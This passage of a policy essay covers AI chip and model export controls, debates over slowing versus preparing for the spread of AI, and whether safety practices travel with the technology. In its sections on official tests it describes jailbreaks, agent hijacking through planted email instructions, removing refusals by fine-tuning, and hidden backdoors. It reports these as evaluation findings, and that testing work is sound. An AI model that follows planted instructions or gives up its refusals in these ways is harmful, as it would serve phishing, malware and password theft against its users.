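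The small-order exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed each final recipient 1,700 H100s a year. At 38 H100s per copy, that is enough to run 44 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the rule's limits would have done little to stop someone running a dangerous model.

The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4 and about three times the amount Kenya could rent for $43 million. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to most countries and had to store them securely abroad. The control also applied to models that foreigners trained on chips made with American technology, and to adapted versions of them. If an American cloud company helped a customer from outside the allied group train a model this large, it was supposed to ask whether the customer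 planned to take the weights abroad.

Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, however much computing went into them. There is little point in protecting a closed model's weights when anyone can download a better model. But the second exemption also meant that whoever published the best open-weight model, possibly a Chinese company, would partly determine which American weights the law protected.

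CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security aims but reported "substantial concern" among partner states about its complexity and reach. Poland and Portugal, despite being members of NATO and the EU, were in the same group as most of the world, while Germany and Spain could buy freely. The incoming Trump administration also disliked the rule and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), planned something simpler.

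On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised to repeal and replace it. A year later it had taken none of the necessary steps, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. The rule therefore remained in the regulations, and a later administration could in principle start enforcing it. Because the department never enforced the rule, nobody knows how well its limits would have worked.

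### The withdrawn draft and the rules in force

In February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft to replace the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world unless the US approved them. The department withdrew it on 13 March, and an official said it "was always a draft and remains a draft" (Freifeld, 2026).

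Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) sets out the leaked terms for US reviews of AI chip exports. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for the Gulf, would have faced the lightest requirements. Larger projects would have needed clearance before the buyer could apply for a licence. A single buyer that wanted more than 200,000 chips would have needed security assurances from its own government and a matching investment in American AI.

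A GB300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so a free allowance of 1,000 GB300s is somewhat larger than the Diffusion Rule's. But the draft would have been stricter for close allies, because France and Japan would also have needed permission for large projects. Saif Khan, a former Biden official quoted by Fudan University, accepted that the draft could help prevent diffusion but worried that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security. The university's account also describes American inspections of foreign data centres. Some of that account is conjecture about how officials might have applied a text they never published.

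With the Diffusion Rule unenforced and its replacement gone, a patchwork of narrower measures governs chip exports: the older licence requirements for certain countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries, the UAE's list of exempt buyers, the November 2026 rule on diversion and rented computing, and separate deals such as Qatar's.

China itself can now buy some good chips. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that since January, American officials have considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The seller must show that American customers won't face delays. For each product, it may send China at most half the computing power it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the United States.

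Analysts at IAPS and CNAS, whom Fudan University cites, warned that these sales could help China catch up. If so, the sales could also shorten the lag for everyone who downloads Chinese models. A serious argument for the administration's approach is that Chinese companies with enough Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. But a government that wants to contain dangerous abilities can hardly gain much by limiting Kenya's chips while allowing chip sales to the developers whose models Kenya would download.

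### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments should treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would report each buyer and resale, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Developers would guard their model weights and build safeguards into their models. These measures were meant to keep catastrophic abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They proposed deterrence rather than export limits for the rivalry between superpowers.

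The case for controls depends on attackers having the advantage over defenders. A new pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and power grid operators may take years to install a software fix because they can't easily shut down their equipment. If one successful attack could kill millions of people, giving everyone the same tools would not protect the victims.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks a permanent ban on access would fail and would require intolerable surveillance. She distinguishes two targets for policy: the frontier and a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier always requires enormous clusters, so chip controls can limit how many organisations get there. A fixed ability may be expensive to achieve the first time, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so chip controls cannot prevent its spread for long.

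She would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Utilities could use it to repair their systems, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Short delays before developers publish dangerous abilities would lengthen the buffer, as would tests that give earlier warning of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

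Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. They estimate that nonproliferation delays the spread of AI by at most a few months, and expect a government that wants a longer delay to require licences for models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers travel. The United States tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This precedent is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws also helps attackers.

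The events of 2026 support a short delay more than either permanent control or free release. Releasing Mythos to selected defenders first gave them useful time, since Kimi K3 still fell well short of the best American models on the long simulated attack. The June export order probably gained no time. If Anthropic's tests of the exploit are right, officials closed one route while another that involved no delay stayed open.

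Access restrictions can also delay defenders, leaving them less time to prepare before attackers get similar models. ENISA did not get access to Mythos until five months after it was announced. If open-weight models trailed Mythos by six or seven months, the agency had only one or two months before attackers could download something similar. Giving allied defenders access sooner would have helped more than keeping the model secret for another month.

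Preparation has its own weakness, since six months is very little time for a hospital or a water company. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and that governments have done little to fix this. Toner also concedes that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. Governments therefore have a reason to lengthen the buffer where they can do so with few drawbacks, for example by asking developers to hold back a dangerous model until the makers of widely used software have repaired the flaws it finds.

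### Trading access for commitments

Some analysts favor a middle course between blocking AI and sharing it freely, in which the United States would offer chips and models in return for commitments, as nuclear suppliers do with reactors. Winter-Levy discussed this approach in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) on how widely the United States should share its AI with ambitious states such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Diffusion Rule's offer to double a country's chip limit was a bargain of this kind.

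Miller's findings suggest that attaching conditions to sales should work when the buyer needs regular supplies, the seller can check what the buyer does, and no rival offers the same goods without conditions. AI chips meet the first of these requirements well, hosted models meet the first two, and downloaded models meet none.

The UAE is the best test so far of trading chips for security promises. The bargain changed its behaviour, since G42 built a compliance system to get its chips. But the July 2026 rule lifted G42's licence conditions until April 2027, which removed the main tool for enforcing such promises. Washington also wanted Emirati investment, and under the withdrawn draft it would have asked other large buyers for the same. A supplier that wants money and political loyalty as well as security in return for access may accept weaker security from a buyer that offers enough of the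 other two.

In late 2026, China still seems unable to fill large chip orders that the United States refuses. Companies often argue that China would take those sales, but Toner said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this is disconnected from what China can do, because it can't make enough chips to offer the UAE the same deal. China's chip production is growing, however, and Washington's bargaining position will weaken as Huawei becomes able to fill foreign orders, much as the position of American reactor makers did. Commitments that take years to negotiate may therefore come too late.

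### Monopoly and the pull of other suppliers

Recipient states have reason to suspect that controls also protect American business. The White House gave critics good evidence of this when it made it a goal that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and promised to keep frontier training at home. Fudan University accuses Washington of making itself the gatekeeper of advanced computing, which designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the profits. As a Chinese university, Fudan has an obvious interest in this argument, and China also restricts exports when that suits it.

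States without nuclear weapons have always made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promised to disarm but have only partly done so. AI controls include no comparable promise. No American or Chinese company has agreed to stop at a given level of ability while others catch up. A recipient state that accepts limits on its own chips gets no limit on anyone else's and has no vote on when the limits end.

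The security reasons can still be valid. A model that helps a beginner make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer makes a large profit. But a state that suspects a commercial motive will ask for proof of the danger, and secret criteria can't provide it. Rules that applied equally to American companies' own releases would be easier to accept, though the companies would resist them.

Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted after the June order that foreigners would have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, largely from China. In Froman (2026), *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he expects some countries to prefer sovereignty even if it means using inferior technology, which would undermine Washington's aim of having allies build on American systems.

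The evidence from the months after the order is mixed. The EU and the UAE kept dealing with American developers. Singapore switched to Alibaba's Qwen seven months before the order, so the order can't have caused the switch. Large organisations change suppliers slowly, and some may be preparing to switch without announcing it.

American restrictions on chips have so far mostly made buyers negotiate harder with Washington, since they can't get comparable quantities elsewhere. A state that uses American models, however, can download a Chinese alternative within hours and keep its American contract. It can thus become less dependent on the United States without breaking with it, and Washington may not notice until the next time it threatens to cut off access.

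## Whether safety practices spread with the technology

A state that replaces a hosted American model, such as Anthropic's, with a downloaded Chinese one changes its safeguards as well as its supplier. The American company's filters no longer check officials' requests, and no provider looks for signs of misuse. The new model will probably still refuse some requests, but whoever runs it can change that.

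### Safeguards, security rules and institutions

People who hope that safety will spread with AI may mean different things by "safety." They may mean safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, which limit what a model does for its users. They may mean security rules, which protect chips and weights from thieves and unapproved customers. Or they may mean institutions and norms, such as a government testing institute or a company's habit of delaying a release after a bad test.

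A deal can bring security controls, model safeguards or testing expertise without the others. G42 built a compliance system to get its American chips, but a secure data centre can still run a model that never refuses a request. A Kenyan hospital that uses Fable 5 gets Anthropic's filters, but the Kenyan government doesn't gain staff who can test models. Kenya also belongs to an international network of AI testing institutes, which gives it methods and contacts but no chips or models.

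### What survives each route

| Route | Safeguards on the model | Security rules | Institutions and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider's filters, refusals and monitoring | The provider's own | Few, unless the state also tests the model |
| Imported chips | None | Licence conditions, if there are any | Staff who handle compliance |
| Rented compute | None on a model the customer trains | Checks on the customer | Few |
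| Open-weight models | Trained refusals, which users can weaken or remove | None | Sometimes the developer's test results |
| Skilled people | None | What they know about protecting weights | Habits from earlier employers |
| Stolen weights | Trained refusals at most | None | None |
| Distillation | Whatever the copier chooses to imitate | None | None |
| Alliances and pooling | Those of any shared model | Whatever the members agree | Shared tests and standards |

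Hosted access preserves the most safeguards, but the provider decides what counts as dangerous and can get this wrong. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when American frontier models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. Strict filters can push a legitimate defender towards a model with weaker ones.

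An open-weight model keeps only the safeguards its developer trained into it. Its refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so further training can change them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. If Kenya adapted a model to Swahili for its nurses, it would need to retest the model's refusals in both Swahili and English.

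Someone who steals a model's weights gets its trained refusals but not the filters on the provider's servers. Someone who distills a model has more choice, because they pick which answers to copy. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek collected Claude's inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents, DeepSeek was copying a kind of restraint that most people would not call a safeguard. Neither a thief nor a distiller has to report to anyone or keep safeguards they don't want.

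Engineers who change companies may bring better safety habits with them. Someone who has seen a frontier developer postpone a release knows what the tests involve and how long they take. But that engineer can't postpone a release at a new company unless its managers agree. The evidence is thin because data on DeepSeek's researchers cover where they had worked but not how they test models.

### Official tests of Chinese open-weight models

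The US testing centre CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models in September 2025. The study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. In that test, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

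CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them, for example in an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The 94% figure applies only when someone uses the jailbreak, so it doesn't show how often the model answers a plainly worded malicious request. The ratio of 12 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If attackers hijacked the American agents 1% of the time, the DeepSeek figure would be 12%, but at 5% it would be 60%.

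Ticong (2025) points out in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers also ran downloaded copies of the models, not DeepSeek's own service. Any filters on DeepSeek's servers were therefore missing. This was the right test for a ministry that plans to host the model itself, but its results apply less to people who use DeepSeek's app. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has published weights, but NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the American group. The summary therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's training and how much from the difference between open and closed models.

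The study also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests are therefore worth repeating in other countries, though a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to presentation.

The most detailed test of safeguards so far is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tested the model on them with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which suggests that Z.ai put some effort into its refusals.

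CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks that required it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. The wording of these tasks was not overtly malicious. The model had up to 300 turns for each task and never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

These tests have limits too. The cyber test had only 30 requests, so a model that answered three would score 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct. Defenders also write attack code to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that never refuses such requests isn't failing in every case.

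CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, and the Chinese models without any extra filters, as a user would have them after a download. It therefore compared two products rather than two ways of training models to refuse requests. Kenya could narrow the gap by adding its own filters, but a criminal group wouldn't add them, and CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. CAISI's results show how easily the model can be misused through prompts alone, and a determined user could do at least that much.

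GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

Resistance to hijacking probably spreads better than refusals do. A Kenyan tax office has no reason to remove a feature that stops a stranger's email from taking over its AI agent. Refusals restrain the person running the model, who may want to remove them. A state that downloads a model can therefore get real protection for its own systems, even though publishing the weights does little to protect anyone from a hostile user.

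In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They called the evaluation preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model. They turned off the American models' filters to measure their maximum capabilities, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards between countries.

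Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts. In the separate test of attacks on browser software, it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Its limited ability reduces the danger from its weak safeguards for now, but that protection will shrink as open-weight models improve.

The official tests show no clear trend in Kimi's safeguards. CAISI's evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability, censorship and downloads but gave no results for malicious requests. Z.ai's hijacking results look better than DeepSeek's from a year earlier, but CAISI changed its attacks between the two tests.

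In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee also wants Congress to support an American alternative, but the risk applies to any model, as the hidden backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* showed. A recipient state should therefore test the copy it will use, in its own languages and on its own tasks.

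### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with G42 that came with promises to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) called the agreement behind those promises binding and the first of its kind. Its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading, because the parties are the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments.

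Normally, only the companies that sign a contract can enforce it, so an Emirati patient harmed by a carelessly developed medical model probably couldn't. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) said five months later that the companies were carrying out their commitments with "support and oversight" from both governments. Oversight is more than consultation, but it's unclear what either government could do if a company broke a commitment.

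The agreement covers cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and responsible AI, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans*. The agreement's results differ sharply across these areas.

There is some evidence that security practices changed. Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences for AI chips in the UAE under the Biden administration, and it credits this largely to its work on meeting strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. This is Microsoft's own account, and it concerns Microsoft's data centres more than G42's. But there was also an outside check, because the Commerce Department had to be satisfied before it issued a licence.

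The visible results on responsible AI are new organisations. The companies announced centres in Abu Dhabi in 2024, and in 2025 they founded a Responsible AI Future Foundation with the city's AI university to promote good practice across the Middle East and the Global South. The foundation may do useful research, but its creation doesn't show that G42 changed, delayed or cancelled any product.

G42 also published its own safety framework in February 2025. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it and 15 other companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had promised to explain how they would measure severe risks and what they would do if a model became too dangerous. G42's framework begins with two dangers, help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and sets protections that become stricter as a model's abilities grow.

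A board inside G42 applies this framework, and no regulator enforces it. It also fits hosted models better than open ones. G42 could monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but it published the weights of K2 Think, so it can't monitor what people do with the copies they download.

### The safety institutes and their new name

The international network of testing institutes, formed in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and the Gulf states are not members.

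The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described its focus as rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI. The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. It became CAISI in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and CAISI is now CAISSI.

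The new names reflect a narrower purpose, at least in Washington. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the institute's tasks. But the institute must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help the United States dominate international standards. In February 2026, NIST said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network's discussions.

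The network has produced shared methods. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test of AI agents that Britain, Singapore and Japan led in 2025. The test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In December 2025, members met in San Diego and agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not just the models. According to UK AISI, they had not yet settled how.

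The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first joint guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) starts with how to define what a test is for and then how to choose one. This is helpful for a state like Kenya, which can learn to test models long before it can build them. If Kenya wrote questions about malaria in Swahili, it could use them to test every model a supplier offered.

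The guidance doesn't bind members, and the American institute's agreements with developers are voluntary. A government that measures a model's dangers still has to decide whether to block, delay or buy it, and may have no power to block or delay it. So far, the clearest effects on developers have come from individual institutes with access to unreleased models, above all Britain's, rather than from the network as a whole.

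### Chinese rules and a delayed release

China has both binding rules and voluntary frameworks. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government content rules. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A separate AI safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of open models, but is voluntary. In July 2026, the authorities started to build a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

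The binding rules apply to services inside China, but some of their effects seem to reach users abroad through the model weights. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured the share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Part of the difference could come from the Chinese text that Moonshot used for training. Whatever the cause, a Singaporean ministry that used the model in Chinese would get answers that agreed with more of the Party's talking points than one that used it in English.

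By comparison, GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks on software. Companies seem to train models more consistently for what their own regulator checks, so a recipient state shouldn't assume that a model approved in China meets that state's own safety standards.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of a release norm that might be spreading. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026, according to U.S. Department of Commerce records. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company held back the weights while it completed safety work. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

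Anthropic had held back Mythos in April for similar reasons, so Z.ai may have been following its example. Chinese officials had also signalled concern about AI's dangers. But the delay lasted only 11 days. Moonshot had planned the same gap between launching Kimi K3 in July and publishing its weights. A company can earn money from hosted access during such a gap even if it does no safety work.

Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. On other tests it was six or seven months behind the frontier, and noze notes that Z.ai adjusted the time limit on one cyber test for each model's speed, which makes the scores harder to compare. The model's licence is close to a standard permissive one, with an extra clause that applies above $10 billion, so it doesn't seem to require users to keep any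 safeguards. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

### Countries with EU-style laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in several ways. It puts stricter duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and it requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

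The law is binding and the science ministry enforces it, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is at least €15 million. The Korean government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year on fines. Current Korean models are probably below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so its safety duties would mostly apply to American and Chinese developers. It is too early to say whether the law has changed what any of these developers do.

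Kazakhstan belongs to both the Chinese AI organisation and Pax Silica, and has an AI law that sorts systems by risk. A government can adopt European risk categories while buying its technology elsewhere. It then needs inspectors who understand the systems, and finding them is harder than copying a law.

### Four ways that policies spread

Political scientists usually distinguish four ways a policy spreads between governments. In coercion, a stronger government makes the policy a condition for something a weaker one needs. In competition, governments adjust their rules to avoid losing business to each other. Learning means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. Imitation means copying it because a respected government has it, with less attention to whether it works.

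In a 2008 study of anti-smoking policies in the 675 largest American cities, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found evidence that policies spread through learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities were better at learning than small ones. The comparison is loose because national governments are more independent than cities, but a small AI ministry, like a small town's health department, has few people to study what happened elsewhere, and copying is quicker.

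G42 adopted its security measures mainly through coercion, because it needed licences and Washington wanted assurances. It also had a commercial reason to comply, since American tenants won't store their model weights in a data centre they don't trust. Its safety framework looks more like imitation, because it uses similar thresholds and levels to American developers' frameworks and no chip licence is known to have depended on it.

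South Korea shows several mechanisms. Its lawmakers could study the European law and adopted much of its structure, which could be either learning or imitation. The low fines point to competition, because a country that wants a large AI industry doesn't want to deter investors. The testing network is meant for learning, although its new name fits the wishes of its most powerful member. Members may also have found it easier to agree on measurement than on safety.

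Z.ai's delay is harder to classify. The company could have learned from Mythos, imitated Anthropic to look responsible, or responded to pressure from Beijing. These explanations imply different behaviour later. A company that had learned from Mythos would delay dangerous models for longer than harmless ones, while one under pressure would stop delaying once officials lost interest.

### How much safety access can buy

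Some analysts hope that suppliers can trade chips and models for safety commitments. How much they can ask for depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose that an offer with safety conditions is worth A to the buyer, that its best alternative without conditions is worth B, and that meeting the conditions costs c. The buyer will accept only if

A − c ≥ B

so the supplier can't impose conditions that cost more than A − B.

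As a hypothetical example, if a hosted American model were worth $50 million a year to Kenya and a downloaded Chinese one $45 million, Kenya would accept conditions costing it up to $5 million a year. If American chips were also worth $50 million a year, but Kenya's best alternative were worth only $10 million because Huawei had few chips to sell, Kenya would accept conditions costing up to $40 million. The example illustrates why chips give American suppliers more bargaining power than models do. As open-weight models or Chinese chips improve, Kenya's alternatives become more valuable and American suppliers can demand less in return.

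The UAE's case supports only part of this argument. G42 did adopt security measures in exchange for chips. But the US government exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026, citing the UAE's role as a defence partner, even though China still couldn't offer comparable chips. Competition for customers was therefore not the only reason for dropping conditions, and perhaps not the main one. A supplier may give up safety conditions to get other things it wants from a buyer, even when it has no rival.

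Competition is easier to see in model exports. The American export program sets conditions on where products come from, not on how safely buyers use them. The United States, the main supplier, also sometimes discourages recipients from adopting safety rules. Its AI opportunity statement opposes restrictions, and the new institute has a duty to resist foreign regulation.

Some evidence suggests that safety practices do spread with the technology. For safety reasons, Anthropic keeps records of requests to Fable 5, even though it loses business by doing so. ChinaTechNews reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House on 29 September 2026. If the companies keep to the agreement, every country that uses their hosted models will benefit without having to negotiate. But the agreement gives those countries no right to check compliance,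 and no protection once they switch to a downloaded model.

Access deals therefore seem to spread security rules more easily than safeguards or institutions. A supplier wants to protect its chips and can inspect a building, at least before it delivers the next shipment. It has less reason to pay for a Kenyan testing institute, which might find faults in its models. Recipients will probably have to develop their own ability to test models, with help from the network and from states like Britain that already have it.

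### Telling practice from wording

A government or company can easily copy a safety policy without following it, so the best evidence of practice is a decision that went against the organisation's interest, such as postponing a launch after a bad test or turning away a profitable customer. A developer that delays a release could publish test results from before and after the delay to show outsiders what its safety work changed. Z.ai could do this for GLM-5.3 by letting a testing institute compare the launched model with the published weights.

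An audit is better evidence that a safety practice has spread if the auditor chooses what to inspect and can publish a bad result without the company's permission. Budgets and job advertisements are also useful evidence, because a ministry that requires tests of high-risk systems but employs nobody who can run them has adopted only the wording of the practice.

A company's behaviour after the pressure ends is especially informative. If G42 still checks every workload and rejects suspicious customers while it is exempt from licensing, these practices have probably become established. The same behaviour after a permanent exemption would be stronger evidence, because G42 would no longer need a renewal.

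The end of South Korea's grace period will test whether its AI rules influence foreign developers. The science ministry could then demand risk assessments from a developer and fine it for refusing, but $20,000 is a trivial sum for a company the size of OpenAI. A change in the model offered to Korean users would be better evidence of that influence than a fine.

Institutes could measure some of this directly by giving the same malicious requests to a hosted model in several countries and languages, and repeating the test after each update. For open-weight models, they could test the versions that ministries and hospitals run, with their local adaptations and filters, because these may behave quite differently from the developer's original. If Kenya found that its Swahili assistant no longer refused some malicious requests, and fixed this before giving the assistant to nurses, it would be practising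 safety even without a law or framework on the subject.
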